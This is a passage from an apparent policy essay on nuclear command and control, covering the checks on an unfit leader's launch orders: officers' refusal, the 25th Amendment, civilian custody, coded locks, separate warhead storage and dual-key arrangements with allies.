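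Trump had not used a nuclear weapon in the war by early December, but that does little to show whether the warning was wrong. Slovic and McDermott described a higher risk, not a certainty, and Modern Diplomacy's *Managing Nuclear Risk* (2026) argues that the probability cannot be calculated scientifically because there are too few past cases.

The research is more useful as a reason to change procedures than as a test of fitness. Daniel Post, a professor at the US Naval War College who used to advise Strategic Command on nuclear strikes, told NTI's *Risky Business* that a president should at least have to consult a wide range of advisers when there is time. That would help with a healthy president's ordinary biases as well as with illness.

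### The major who asked about a sane president

If nobody has recognised that a leader is unfit by the time an order comes, the people who receive it are the last check. In late 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training in California to launch nuclear missiles, asked his instructors how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president.

The Air Force took Hering off the course. He explained that he would turn his key on a lawful order, but wanted to know what checks existed on the person giving it. The Air Force replied that a launch officer had no need to know. A board then recommended his discharge for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership, and he left the service in 1975 after more than 20 years.

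The Air Force argued, reasonably, that a launch officer in an underground capsule cannot assess the president's mental state, and that an enemy might doubt that the missiles would ever be launched if every crew insisted on trying. But someone with more information must then make that assessment, and the Air Force did not tell Hering who that was. His question still has no good answer, because the codes confirm only that the president gave the order.

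The launch system also limits what a crew could achieve by refusing. Two of the five crews in a squadron are enough to launch its missiles, so at least four have to refuse to stop them. If each crew independently refuses with probability *f*, the chance of that is:

5*f*⁴(1 − *f*) + *f*⁵

If *f* is 20%, refusals stop the launch less than 1% of the time. Even if *f* is 50%, they stop it only 19% of the time. Both figures are for just one of the nine squadrons. To protect the deterrent, the design lets a launch go ahead when a few crews are dead, cut off or unwilling, even if the unwilling crews are right to refuse.

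### Which orders must officers refuse?

American service members must obey lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones. Knight-Boyle notes that disobeying a lawful order can bring up to five years' confinement in peacetime, and death in wartime. An officer who refuses an order could therefore face these penalties if a court later decides it was lawful.

Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told the Senate in 2017 that nuclear orders have to meet the same legal tests as any other military order. A strike must serve a real military purpose (necessity) and aim at military targets rather than civilians (distinction), and the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military gain (proportionality). He said that if he had doubted an order's legality while in command, he would have raised the question and declined to proceed until someone had answered it.

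None of these tests concerns the president's state of mind. A sane president could order something illegal, and a confused one could pick a strike that lawyers had already reviewed. Officers would have a duty to refuse an order to destroy a city out of spite, but that duty might well not apply to a bad decision that came with a plausible military reason.

The check also depends on very few people. Launch crews get no explanation of the order, and Feaver testified that everyone presumes an order arriving through the chain of command is legal. Only the senior officers at the command centre and the commander of Strategic Command would know enough to object. In an interview with Knight-Boyle, Kehler said their job would be "not [to] say 'no'" but to tell the president they needed more information. The resulting delay might stop a drunk or panicking president.

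A determined president could get around an officer's refusal. Brian McKeon told the same hearing that if the commander of Strategic Command resisted, the president could have the Secretary of Defense order him to go ahead, and could replace either of them. Senator Ed Markey said he did not think the country should trust generals to be a check on the president at all. The law professor Matthew Waxman and the political scientist Richard Betts, whom Knight-Boyle quotes, think disobedience is unreliable as a safeguard without clear legal backing. Schlesinger's and Milley's precautions lacked that backing.

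Refusing orders has also become a political issue. In November 2025, six Democratic members of Congress released a video reminding troops that they could refuse illegal orders, and Trump accused them of sedition.

War makes refusal even less likely, which is why Weaver worried most about a president who is erratic in wartime. Kehler thought a president was most likely to suggest using nuclear weapons in a crisis or a regional war, perhaps one that had grown beyond what anyone expected. Officers would then have what he called an "entering argument", a clear reason to be discussing nuclear weapons, and an unjustified order could look much like a justified one.

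### Section 4 of the 25th Amendment

Presidents have often given up their powers briefly by choice. Section 3 of the amendment allows this, and House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2020) cite Reagan and George W. Bush, who each did so for a few hours during medical procedures. Section 4 is for a president who cannot or will not step aside:

1. The vice president and a majority of the heads of the 15 cabinet departments, so at least eight, declare in writing to the leaders of Congress that the president is unable to do the job. A body created by Congress, such as Raskin's commission, could take the cabinet's place.
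2. The vice president immediately becomes acting president, with launch authority.
3. The president can reply in writing that no inability exists. The vice president and the cabinet majority then have four days to repeat their declaration. Otherwise the president gets the powers back.
4. If they repeat it, Congress has to meet within 48 hours if it is not already sitting, and has 21 days to decide. Unless two-thirds of both houses vote against the president, the president returns to power.

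Nobody has ever used section 4 of the 25th Amendment, according to the International Bar Association's *Comment and analysis*. In January 2021 the House asked Vice President Mike Pence to use it after the attack on the Capitol, and he refused.

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Land-based missiles launch after crews receive an order | About 2 minutes |
| Submarine missiles are ready after an order | About 15 minutes |
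| Vice president takes over under section 4 | No minimum, once nine people have signed |
| Raskin's commission examines the president and reports | Up to 6 days after Congress orders it |
| Congress settles a dispute under section 4 | Up to 25 days after the president objects, or 27 if Congress has to be recalled |

If the vice president and eight cabinet members already agreed, they could sign the first transfer of power within an hour, without warning the president. Reaching agreement would take longer. The president appointed those eight, can dismiss them if the plan leaks, and can still order a launch while they decide.

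Most scholars think the vice president stays in charge during the four days in step 3, but an angry president could dispute this. Duty officers at the Pentagon might then hear from two people who each claimed launch authority, a situation similar to the confusion in Moscow in August 1991.

Section 4 also covers only inability. A president who is reckless but alert and well organised might not qualify, and Congress would have to use impeachment instead. In 2021 the House moved unusually fast, impeaching Trump a week after the Capitol attack, but the Senate trial ended a month later, after he had left office.

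### Removal in parliamentary and personalist systems

A parliament can remove a prime minister without proving illness. A simple majority in the House of Commons is enough to bring down a British government, and a prime minister's own party can force a resignation sooner. In July 2022 more than 50 members of Boris Johnson's government resigned within about two days, and he announced that he would resign too. But he remained prime minister, with authority over Britain's nuclear weapons, until September.

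Britain is vulnerable when a prime minister suddenly falls ill, because no one automatically takes over. When Boris Johnson was in intensive care with COVID-19 in April 2020, the foreign secretary, Dominic Raab, stood in for him, but ministers would not say who could authorise a nuclear strike. Israel handled a similar emergency better in January 2006, when Ariel Sharon's powers passed to his deputy, Ehud Olmert, within hours of Sharon's severe stroke. But Sharon was obviously incapacitated, so his fitness to govern was not in dispute.

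Dictatorships vary more than democracies in how easily an unfit leader can be recognised or removed. In October 1964 the Soviet leadership called Nikita Khrushchev back from holiday and voted him out within two days. His colleagues could do this because the party had power of its own. Joseph Stalin had run a personalist regime with nuclear weapons, and his colleagues could not even check on his health. When he did not come out of his rooms on 1 March 1953, his guards were afraid to go in. They found him on the floor that night, after a stroke, and doctors did not arrive until the next morning.

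Fear of that kind makes it hard to recognise, disobey or remove an unfit leader. People around a personalist ruler have good reason not to mention signs of illness, and an officer who questions an order may be risking his own life and his family's. The 2026 constitution removed the North Korean parliament's formal power to dismiss Kim Jong Un, which it had never been likely to use. Anyone who wanted to remove him would probably have to use force, and he could order a nuclear strike while they were trying.

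## What do custody rules, locks and separate storage prevent?

People who cannot remove a leader in time might still be able to keep the weapons out of his reach for a while. In the first years of the nuclear age, an American president who wanted to use an atomic bomb had to get it from a civilian agency first. Governments have since relied on other safeguards, such as coded locks, rules against working alone, and storing warheads away from missiles. Most of these were meant to stop thieves and disobedient soldiers, so it is unclear how much any of them would slow down the leader.

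### Civilians with the bombs

Under the 1946 Atomic Energy Act, the American bombs were in the custody of the Atomic Energy Commission, five civilians appointed by the president. The armed forces disliked this from the start. In November 1947 General Lewis Brereton, who chaired the committee linking the commission to the military, asked for "actual custody of the completed weapons" so that the services would always be ready to use them.

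*History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), describes a debate in New Mexico in May 1948 over whether the military should have custody of the bombs. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, said that the bombs were too complicated for soldiers to look after. The next day General Kenneth Nichols said that the services wanted the bombs within reach in an emergency, and thought that crews could not rely on a weapon they had never handled, assembled or repaired. Bradbury's objection soon weakened, because by 1950 the military had 1,500 trained people who were already doing most of the inspection and maintenance.

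Truman opposed giving the military custody of atomic bombs because he was concerned about who would decide to drop one, and training could not resolve that. He also had political reasons for refusing in July 1948, and told his Secretary of Defense, James Forrestal, that they could reconsider after the election. Rivalry between the services weakened the military's case. Truman's budget director thought it would be terrible to hand atomic bombs to "competing, jealous, insubordinate Services".

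The design of the early bombs made a compromise possible. Their nuclear cores were separate, and crews inserted them before use, so the commission could give up the rest of the bomb and keep the core. By the end of July 1950, a month into the Korean War, 89 bombs without cores were at British bases. In April 1951 Truman released nine complete bombs to the head of the Air Force. Dwight Eisenhower released thousands:

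| End of fiscal year | Weapons in civilian custody | Weapons in military custody |
|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 1,152 | 9 |
| 1955 | 1,499 | 781 |
| 1957 | 3,578 | 2,250 |
| 1959 | 3,968 | 8,337 |

For a few years Eisenhower left the most powerful weapons, those above 600 kilotons, with the civilian commission, even on military bases and ships. Civilian custodians proved impractical at sea, so from autumn 1956 the commission made its custodians the ships' captains and base commanders, the same officers who might have to use the weapons. Early in 1959 Eisenhower gave the military all the weapons at its bases and on its ships. The commission kept only a reserve, which by the mid-1960s had shrunk to about 1,800 weapons, or 6% of the total. Giving up the reserve in 1967 cut 36 jobs and saved $293,000 a year.

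Civilian custody made a launch slower and more public, but it never gave the commission a veto, because the commission had to release the bombs if the president told it to. In 1953 the commission estimated that a president's order would take 12 minutes just to reach the storage site, and the Defense Department thought this was optimistic. People then had to hand over the weapons, insert the cores, load the aircraft and fly to the target. Knight-Boyle notes that in the late 1940s Strategic Air Command expected to need 40 to 45 days to go to war, and by 1957 only two hours. A president who ordered an attack in a rage in 1948 would have had weeks to change his mind, though nobody had planned the delay as a safeguard and hardly anyone seems to have noticed when it was lost.

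### Too many people able to launch

Once commanders had complete weapons, a president could also give them advance permission to fire. Eisenhower first did this in April 1956, for defence against bombers attacking American territory. That spring he also approved a rule letting certain commanders declare an emergency, which would transfer all the commission's finished weapons to the military without a further decision by the president. A revised agreement in March 1960 ended the automatic transfer and left the decision to the Joint Chiefs of Staff or someone above them.

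Broader instructions followed in 1959, and their recipients included the commanders of Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic (Burr, 2001, *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*). These commanders could use nuclear weapons after a major attack on the United States or on large American forces abroad, if there was no time to ask the president or no way to reach him. Their permission lasted only until they could contact him or whoever had taken his place.

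Eisenhower worried about the wording and kept tightening it. He thought giving such authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", and wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions. Even so, most of the text did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks. If Soviet tanks had overrun American troops in West Germany, the commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war himself.

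The earlier calculation assumed that each state had one person who might launch without good reason. If a president and seven commanders could all launch freely, and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of doing so without good reason, the yearly risk would be about 0.8% rather than 0.1%. Eisenhower's conditions made the real increase much smaller, but each commander still had to judge what counted as a major attack. John F. Kennedy left the instructions in place after McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, warned him in January 1961 that a subordinate commander facing a substantial Russian attack could start "the thermonuclear holocaust" if he could not reach the White House.

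Until October 1968, U.S. standing orders called for a full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, even if the attack was an accident or came from only one of them, according to *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012). Lyndon Johnson then changed the orders to allow a limited response against the country that attacked, and to call for a conventional response to a conventional attack. His national security adviser, Walt Rostow, called the old orders "dangerous."

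Later presidents took back more of this authority. Knight-Boyle reports that the last known formal predelegation ended in 1992, when the head of North American air defence lost permission to use low-yield weapons against an attack. Until 1997, missile submarine crews could still physically launch without an outside code. Burr cautions that the public record does not show whether some form of predelegation survives.

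Ending predelegation meant fewer people could start a nuclear war by mistake, but it left the remaining risk concentrated in the president, whom it did nothing to restrain.

### Two people and a code

The two-person rule guards against individuals lower in the chain of command. At least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone can touch a nuclear weapon or its controls, and each must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In 1958 Fred Iklé, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, warned the US Air Force that a mentally disturbed serviceman might set off a weapon, and recommended both this rule and coded locks. The rule is cheap and works against one person who has lost his judgement, but it works less well if one of the two can persuade or threaten the other.

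A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock built into a weapon or its controls. It blocks the signals needed to arm the weapon unless someone enters the right code. The first PALs were fairly simple combination locks, but newer ones are electronic and can disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. A thief who could try ten of a million possible codes before the weapon was disabled would have a one in 100,000 chance of finding the right one.

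American weapons in Europe prompted the first locks. In late 1960 a congressional subcommittee under Representative Chet Holifield inspected them and found bombs already attached to allied aircraft, with only a few American guards to stop anyone taking off. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who went along, later remembered seeing a single young sentry with a rifle. The subcommittee recommended locks on every nuclear weapon in NATO Europe.

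Kennedy stopped sending weapons to NATO allies until there was a plan to lock them, according to the National Security Archive's *JFK Wondered Whether Control of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Assigned to NATO Allies*. Officials wanted the locks to guard against an ally seizing a weapon or "a psychotic attempt to fire one". On 6 June 1962, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those meant for American forces. In March 1963, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* put the lock programme ahead of almost everything else.

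Outside Europe, the locks spread slowly. In 1968 officials were still deciding which weapons in the Pacific should get them. Most of Strategic Air Command's bombers and missiles did not get them until the 1970s, and the navy's submarine missiles got a coded device only in the 1990s. Commanders feared that the code might not arrive in a war, which is the always/never dilemma. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had set the launch codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977, so that looking for the codes would not delay a launch. The Air Force later denied that it had ever used such a code.

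Britain's controls were even looser. Until 1998 its air force had bombs with no coded lock, and the BBC reported in 2007 that crews armed them with a key like one for a bicycle lock. The navy had resisted locks partly because it thought they insulted senior officers by suggesting they might disobey.

Locks can also make a government more willing to deploy its weapons widely. Kennedy's pause ended once the locks were on the way, and in 1968 Pentagon analysts were arguing that even 7,161 nuclear weapons in Europe were more than NATO needed. Each locked weapon was safer than an unlocked one, but thousands of them were close to the likely battlefield.

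### Warheads in one place, missiles in another

Storing warheads separately from missiles, often called de-mating, restores some of the delay that civilian custody once provided. Before a launch, the leader has to order the warheads out of storage. Guards release them, drivers move them, and technicians attach them to the missiles and test the connections. This could take hours or days, and many people would learn that something unusual was happening.

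India, Pakistan and China have all traditionally stored at least most of their warheads apart from their missiles, but they differ in who controls them. In India, civilian scientists have looked after the nuclear cores while the armed forces kept the missiles, so a launch needed cooperation between organisations that do not share a commander. In Pakistan, the military reportedly manages both the warheads and the missiles, so storing them separately would delay a launch but offer little protection against the generals themselves. China has kept most of its warheads in a central store in the mountains of Shaanxi province, with a few at regional missile bases.

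American practice has moved slightly in the same direction. Dumbacher notes that after accidents in Spain and Greenland, Congress limited exercises, and the Air Force can no longer fly training missions with real nuclear weapons. Since 1991 its bombers have normally been off alert, with their bombs in storage. But the country's land-based and submarine missiles still carry their warheads all the time.

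Separate storage is declining in Asia. SIPRI estimated in 2024 that China had put some warheads on missiles in peacetime for the first time, perhaps 24 out of about 500. India is introducing missiles that the army keeps in sealed tubes, where technicians can't easily add a warhead at the last minute, and SIPRI thinks some may already carry one in peacetime. Submarines also make separate storage impractical, because a crew on patrol can't readily return to port for warheads. These are outside estimates, since neither government says how many of its weapons are ready to fire.

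The change has military reasons. An enemy that knows where the warheads are might try to destroy them in storage or on the road. A ready missile or a hidden submarine is harder to destroy, which gives leaders less reason to fire early out of fear. But a ready missile would also let them fire within minutes.

### Who is stopped, and who is only delayed?

The table groups these measures by the person they would have to stop. A hasty leader is one who might change their mind about the order after a few hours, and a determined leader is one who would not.

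| Measure | Thief | Rogue officer | Hasty leader | Determined leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian custody | Little extra protection beyond the guards | Strong until the civilians release the weapon | Adds delay | Adds delay |
| No predelegation | No effect | Removes a legal excuse to fire | No effect | No effect |
| Two-person rule | Helps against a single insider | Strong unless two people conspire | No effect | No effect |
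| PAL | Strong | Strong if he has no code | No effect | No effect |
| Separate storage | Mixed, since moving weapons exposes them | Strong in peacetime | Adds hours or days | Adds delay and witnesses |

A lock strengthens the leader's control. Without one, the officers who hold the weapons could use them without permission, so a ruler who fears a coup has a reason to keep warheads and missiles apart. Once he alone controls the codes, he can more safely hand out weapons that are ready to fire. Good locks could therefore lead a personalist ruler to abandon separate storage, the one arrangement that would have slowed him down.

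Delay could greatly reduce the risk if many unjustified orders are impulsive. Suppose that half of them are, and that a day's wait would stop four-fifths of those. The earlier illustrative risk of 0.1% per leader per year would fall to 0.06%, and the 50-year risk with nine nuclear states would fall from 36% to 24%. All these figures are invented. A determined leader would wait, but the delay would give guards, drivers and technicians more chances to refuse, and his colleagues time to try to remove him.

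A serious weakness of separate storage is that it protects best when a launch is least likely. In a crisis, a government will probably order its warheads onto the missiles early, in case it needs them. Once they are mounted, separate storage no longer delays a launch, just when the leader is under the most strain. An enemy could also see this as preparation to attack. A ruler could abuse the procedure by raising the alert for a plausible reason and giving the unjustified launch order later.

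### Should established powers help new ones?

A new nuclear state may have weak locks, poorly trained guards and no experience of the accidents that made older nuclear powers more careful. Those powers could share what they know, and the United States has done so at least twice.

In the first case, Richard Nixon approved limited help with French missiles and nuclear safety in 1971, and over the next few years the cooperation extended to warhead design. Richard Ullman, a political scientist at Princeton University, revealed the programme in *Foreign Policy* in 1989. American law restricted what officials could tell the French, so in Ullman's account they used "negative guidance": French scientists described their plans, and the Americans told them whether they were on the right track. Help with safety proved hard to separate from help with the arsenal. France probably got safer weapons, but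 it also got better ones, and more cheaply than it could have managed alone.

Washington was more careful with Pakistan. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, American officials feared that extremists might get hold of a Pakistani weapon. *The New York Times* reported in November 2007 that the Bush administration had spent almost $100 million on a secret programme to help protect the arsenal, paying for training, helicopters, night-vision goggles and equipment to detect nuclear material. Pakistan would not show the Americans where its weapons were, so they could not fully check how it used the money. American officials also considered sharing PAL technology but decided against it, partly for legal reasons. Pakistani officers suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden way to disable their weapons, and Pakistan says it developed its own locks.

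The legal problem is Article I of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids the recognised nuclear powers to "assist, encourage, or induce" any other state to make or acquire nuclear weapons. The treaty recognises only states that had tested a nuclear device before 1967, so it permitted help to France, although France did not join until 1992. Pakistan has the bomb but counts as a non-nuclear state under the treaty. Providing fences and training for guards is fairly easy to defend, since neither helps anyone make a weapon. Helping to build a lock into a warhead is much closer to what the treaty forbids. A better warhead is still something a state acquires, although one could argue that a state with a working bomb needs no help to acquire one.

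There is also a political objection, that such help rewards proliferation. If every new nuclear state can expect money and advice, the penalty for building a bomb looks smaller. I doubt

 that any government would build a bomb for the sake of fences and night-vision goggles, given that India and Pakistan faced American sanctions after their 1998 tests. Help that lets a state deploy its weapons sooner or more widely is a more serious concern, because it changes what the state can do with them.

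In a 1992 article in *International Security*, Peter Feaver examined how new nuclear states might handle his always/never dilemma. He expected their choices to depend mainly on how little time they would have to respond to an attack and how far their civilian leaders trusted the army. A state with a small arsenal and a nuclear neighbour may have only minutes, which pushes it towards ready weapons and predelegation. A government that fears a coup has reason to avoid both. Many new nuclear states would face both pressures at once, and locks would not remove the conflict between them.

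Jordan Seng, another political scientist, was more optimistic in a 1997 article in *Security Studies*. He argued that small arsenals are easier to control because fewer people handle the weapons, and leaders can choose and watch those people closely. He added that a small state can protect its weapons by hiding them, so it has less need to fire quickly or to give its officers advance permission to fire, and it may not need sophisticated locks. Feaver replied that hiding weapons often means scattering them among officers whom the leader cannot easily supervise, and that a state with few weapons has more reason to fear losing them all in one attack.

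Seng's argument is fairly convincing for a few dozen warheads in guarded stores, but it weakens as an arsenal grows, and India's and Pakistan's are already well past that size. The argument is also about theft, accidents and disobedient officers. If the danger is instead the leader, a small and closely watched organisation could make things worse, because he has picked everyone who would have to carry out his order, and there are few of them to object.

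## What does a dual-key arrangement prevent?

A dual-key arrangement requires two governments to act before anyone can use a nuclear weapon, so in theory neither can fire it alone. Usually one government owns the weapon and the other hosts it, providing the base and often the missile crew or the pilot. The arrangement relies on the fact that a leader who may pick every officer in his own launch chain cannot pick or dismiss a foreign government's officers.

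### Thor: one key to launch, one to arm

The clearest example is Thor, an American missile that Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) operated from 1958 to 1963. Britain had 60 of them, each with a 1.44-megaton warhead, roughly a hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Under an agreement of February 1958, the two governments had to decide jointly on any launch. Twigge and Scott (2000), in *The Other Other Missiles of October*, describe how this worked:

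1. Orders travelled to the squadrons by two routes, one from Strategic Air Command and the other from the Air Ministry in London.
2. The RAF crew checked the equipment, rolled back the shelter, raised the missile and entered the target.
3. They loaded the fuel and switched the missile to its own power supply.
4. Once authenticated launch codes had arrived, an RAF officer and an American officer each turned a key. The British key started the launch and the American key armed the warhead.

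The whole sequence took 15 minutes, and the crew could pause it eight or two minutes before launch.

The original plan was to store the warheads separately, which would have added a delay of 24 to 57 hours. British intelligence expected only about 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, so in May 1960 the two governments decided to keep the warheads on the missiles. This made the claim of American custody hard to defend. In a paper for the US Secretary of State, Christian Herter, an adviser asked how the United States could claim exclusive custody "when the only real control is possession of one of the firing keys".

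The key was not fully reliable. In 1960 an RAF officer accidentally armed a missile by leaning on the American keyway. Engineers fixed the fault, but another launch officer recalled that finding ways around the dual key was "a game we all played". Because only one American took part in each launch, Twigge and Scott think it almost inconceivable that the Americans could have overridden the British, but not quite impossible that a British crew could have armed a missile alone.

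Two keys at the launch site also did not guarantee that the two governments were in contact. Sir Kenneth Cross, who led the RAF's bombers and missiles during the Cuban missile crisis, said he repeatedly tried to reach the Air Ministry and Strategic Air Command and nobody answered, but his senior staff officer remembered constant contact. If Cross was right, the joint decision might have been left to two fairly junior officers, acting on whatever orders reached them.

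### Jupiter: control that worried Kennedy

The United States also placed 30 Jupiter missiles in Italy and 15 in Turkey. NATO's supreme commander in Europe, an American general, would have ordered a launch after the American and host governments agreed. Americans had custody of the warheads, but according to the National Security Archive, it was sometimes unclear who really controlled the weapons in Turkey until the Kennedy administration tightened the rules.

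Kennedy does not seem to have trusted the arrangement in a crisis. On 22 October 1962, the day he announced the blockade of Cuba, the Joint Chiefs told the custodians to destroy or disable the Jupiters if anyone tried to fire them without his authorisation. The Air Force dismantled the missiles in April 1963 under the secret deal that had helped to end the crisis (National Security Archive, 2023). Washington then gave up the idea of basing strategic missiles in other NATO countries, according to Criss, in *Strategic Nuclear Missiles in Turkey*.

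### The Multilateral Force and its voting problem

American officials had meanwhile proposed a fleet that NATO members would own together, the Multilateral Force. The best-known version, from 1963, would have had 25 surface ships carrying 200 Polaris missiles. Sailors from at least three countries would serve on each ship, so no government could simply order its own crew to sail away with the missiles. In a trial in 1964 and 1965, sailors from seven countries served together on an American destroyer, the *Claude V. Ricketts*, and it went fairly well.

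Voting posed a much harder problem than sharing a ship. Washington insisted on a veto, and other members could reasonably ask for one too. Suppose seven members each had a 90% chance of approving a justified retaliation, independently of the others. The table shows how likely approval would be under different voting rules.

| Rule | Chance of approving a justified retaliation | Could the fleet fire against Washington's wishes? |
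|---|---|---|
| Every member has a veto | 48% | No |
| Only Washington has a veto, and its approval is enough | 90% | No |
| Four of the seven must approve | Over 99% | Yes |

Giving every participating government a veto would have been an excellent check on one reckless leader, but an enemy might have doubted that the fleet would ever fire. Majority voting would have solved that problem, but it would have let other governments fire American-made warheads over the president's objection, and Congress was very unlikely to allow that. If Washington alone had held a veto, the allies would have been paying for missiles that did little to reduce their dependence on the American president.

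Some American officials suggested that Washington might give up its veto if Europe united politically, but this alarmed Moscow, which feared West German control of nuclear weapons. France opposed the plan and Britain was unenthusiastic. In December 1964 Lyndon Johnson stopped pressing the allies to accept the plan, and it faded away. From 1966 NATO instead offered them consultation through its Nuclear Planning Group. All NATO members except France now belong to the group, according to Arab News' *NATO says it agrees to modernize nuclear capabilities* (2026).

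### American bombs and allied pilots

The United States still keeps an estimated 100 to 120 nuclear bombs in Europe, according to *The changing nuclear landscape in Europe* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). The estimates for each base below come from an earlier study, *Nuclear weapons sharing, 2023* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2023).

| Base | Estimated bombs | Who would fly them |
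|---|---|---|
| Kleine Brogel, Belgium | 10–15 | Belgian pilots |
| Volkel, Netherlands | 10–15 | Dutch pilots |
| Büchel, Germany | 10–15 | German pilots |
| Ghedi, Italy | 10–15 | Italian pilots |
| Aviano, Italy | 20–30 | American pilots |
| Incirlik, Turkey | 20–30 | American pilots, who would have to fly in first |

The Americans may also have moved some bombs to Lakenheath, an air base they use in England, in 2025.

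Today's arrangement has no second physical key. The bombs lie in vaults under the aircraft shelters, where American personnel guard and maintain them. If the president authorises their use, these personnel can hand the bombs over to the allied air force, and the American side supplies the codes to unlock them. The host government can veto their use by refusing to send its pilots. This veto is weaker at Aviano and Incirlik, because the pilots there are American. The host could close its airspace or block the runway, but it would have to act against American forces. On these estimates, only about half of the bombs need an allied pilot.

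Other allies have less say. According to a 2022 NATO factsheet, a nuclear mission requires approval by the Nuclear Planning Group and authorisation from the American president and the British prime minister. Kristensen and colleagues cannot see why an American bomb would need the prime minister's permission, and they doubt that so much consultation would be possible in a war. Under NATO's 1962 guidelines, the United States promised to consult its allies "if time permitted". The views of the countries most directly affected, such as those providing the base or aircraft, would get special weight, but those countries would not have a veto.

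### New protection for Europe

Most proposals Europeans discussed in 2025 and 2026 would not create a second key. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced "forward deterrence", under which nuclear-capable French aircraft could temporarily use allied bases. Höller (2026) reported in July, in *Backed by France, Macron sees Germany as nuclear-deterrence ‘vanguard’ in Europe*, that one of these aircraft had visited a German base. By October ten countries had joined the initiative, including Germany, Poland and Britain, according to Meduza's *France and 10 European countries plan to deploy nuclear-capable French jets* (2026). In November France and Sweden held their first joint nuclear-deterrence exercise, without actual weapons (Ruitenberg, 2026, *France and Sweden hold first joint nuclear-deterrence exercise*).

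Chatham House's *Macron’s nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026) stresses that France's offer is not NATO-style nuclear sharing, because the weapons, the command chain and the decision to use them all remain French. A host could ask the aircraft to leave but would have no control over France's submarines. The ten partners would therefore depend on the judgement of whoever is president of France. The Center for Security Studies' *Europe’s Changing Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that the plan needs foundations that can withstand political change. France is due to elect a new president in 2027.

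Britain and France agreed in July 2025 that they could coordinate their nuclear forces, but each government still decides for itself whether to use its own weapons. Britain also plans to buy F-35A aircraft and join the American sharing arrangement, probably with American bombs at RAF Marham from the mid-2030s. This arrangement would be a real dual key, but an unusual one, because an American refusal would not stop a British prime minister from using the nuclear weapons on Britain's own submarines.

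The United States has also considered basing nuclear weapons in more countries. In June 2026, Höller (2026), in *US may consider placing nukes in Poland, Baltic States, report says*, cited a *Financial Times* report of talks on the idea, though no agreement was close. Poland and Lithuania both confirmed that they were discussing their role, ABC News reported in *Poland and Lithuania confirm exploring a bigger role in nuclear deterrence* (2026). By late August, however, a Polish deputy defence minister said that Poland wanted to take part in NATO's deterrence but did not want warheads on its territory, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 8/27/26* (2026). Finland's parliament voted in June to lift the country's ban on nuclear weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Plans Review of Force Posture in Europe*, but Finland does not plan to host any in peacetime.

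### Whose leader does it stop?

| Whose leader gives an unjustified order? | Shared weapons | The owner's other weapons |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's | The host can refuse, if its forces are needed | No effect |
| The host's | The owner can refuse | The host has no access to them |
| Both | No protection if they want the same strike | No effect |
| Neither | No unjustified order to stop, but a justified one may take longer | No effect |

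A dual-key arrangement works best at preventing the host country's leader from launching the weapons alone. In 1962, Fidel Castro urged Khrushchev to use nuclear weapons against the United States if it invaded Cuba. His advice shows the value of keeping such a leader from acting alone, although the weapons in Cuba were under full Soviet control, not a dual key.

A dual-key arrangement does very little to restrain the leader of the country that owns the weapons. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *United States nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that about 100 American bombs are in Europe, out of a military stockpile of roughly 3,700 warheads. If about half of those bombs need an allied pilot, an ally's refusal could block less than 2% of the stockpile. If Belgium refused, for example, the president could order a submarine to launch instead.

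If each leader poses the illustrative risk of 0.1% per year used earlier, and the two decide independently, requiring both to agree would cut the risk from the shared weapons to at most about one in a million per year. Their decisions are unlikely to be independent in a war. The leader of the country that owns the weapons would still pose a risk of almost 0.1% per year, because the arrangement doesn't cover that country's other weapons.

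Sharing may do more good by persuading the host not to build its own bomb. A host with its own arsenal would add another leader who could order a launch, whereas a dual key only lets the host's leader block one. American officials hoped that sharing would satisfy West Germany without a bomb of its own. West Germany never built one, but it had also promised its allies in 1954 not to and faced fierce Soviet opposition, so it is hard to say how much sharing contributed.

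### Could new nuclear states use it?

Two rivals could hardly hold keys to each other's weapons. If India needed Pakistan's consent to retaliate against Pakistan, for example, India's weapons would not deter Pakistan.

A dual-key arrangement between a new nuclear state and its patron is more plausible. If the patron held a second key to the state's whole arsenal, that would restrain an unstable leader much better than NATO's arrangements restrain an American president. But a state usually builds a bomb because it does not trust anyone else to protect it, and a foreign key would make it dependent on another country again. Pakistani officers distrusted even American locks, and no new nuclear state is publicly known to have given a foreign government such a key.

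Patrons are more likely to share weapons if they keep ownership of them. Russia has supplied Belarus with missile launchers that can carry nuclear warheads and trained Belarusian crews to use them. Alexander Lukashenko, the president of Belarus, has claimed a personal veto over any Russian nuclear weapons there, and also said, "These are our weapons and we will use them." Kristensen and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that Russia would let him launch them independently, and in their 2025 study they still could not tell whether any warheads were in Belarus. Even if Lukashenko's veto is real, it would not cover the thousands of warheads in Russia.

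A similar question applies to Saudi Arabia, which signed a defence pact with Pakistan in September 2025. Pakistan's defence minister first suggested the pact covered his country's nuclear capabilities, then said it did not. If Pakistan placed nuclear weapons in the kingdom, keeping control of them would stop a Saudi ruler from using them alone, but it would not change Pakistan's own launch system.

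### Credibility, sovereignty and seizure

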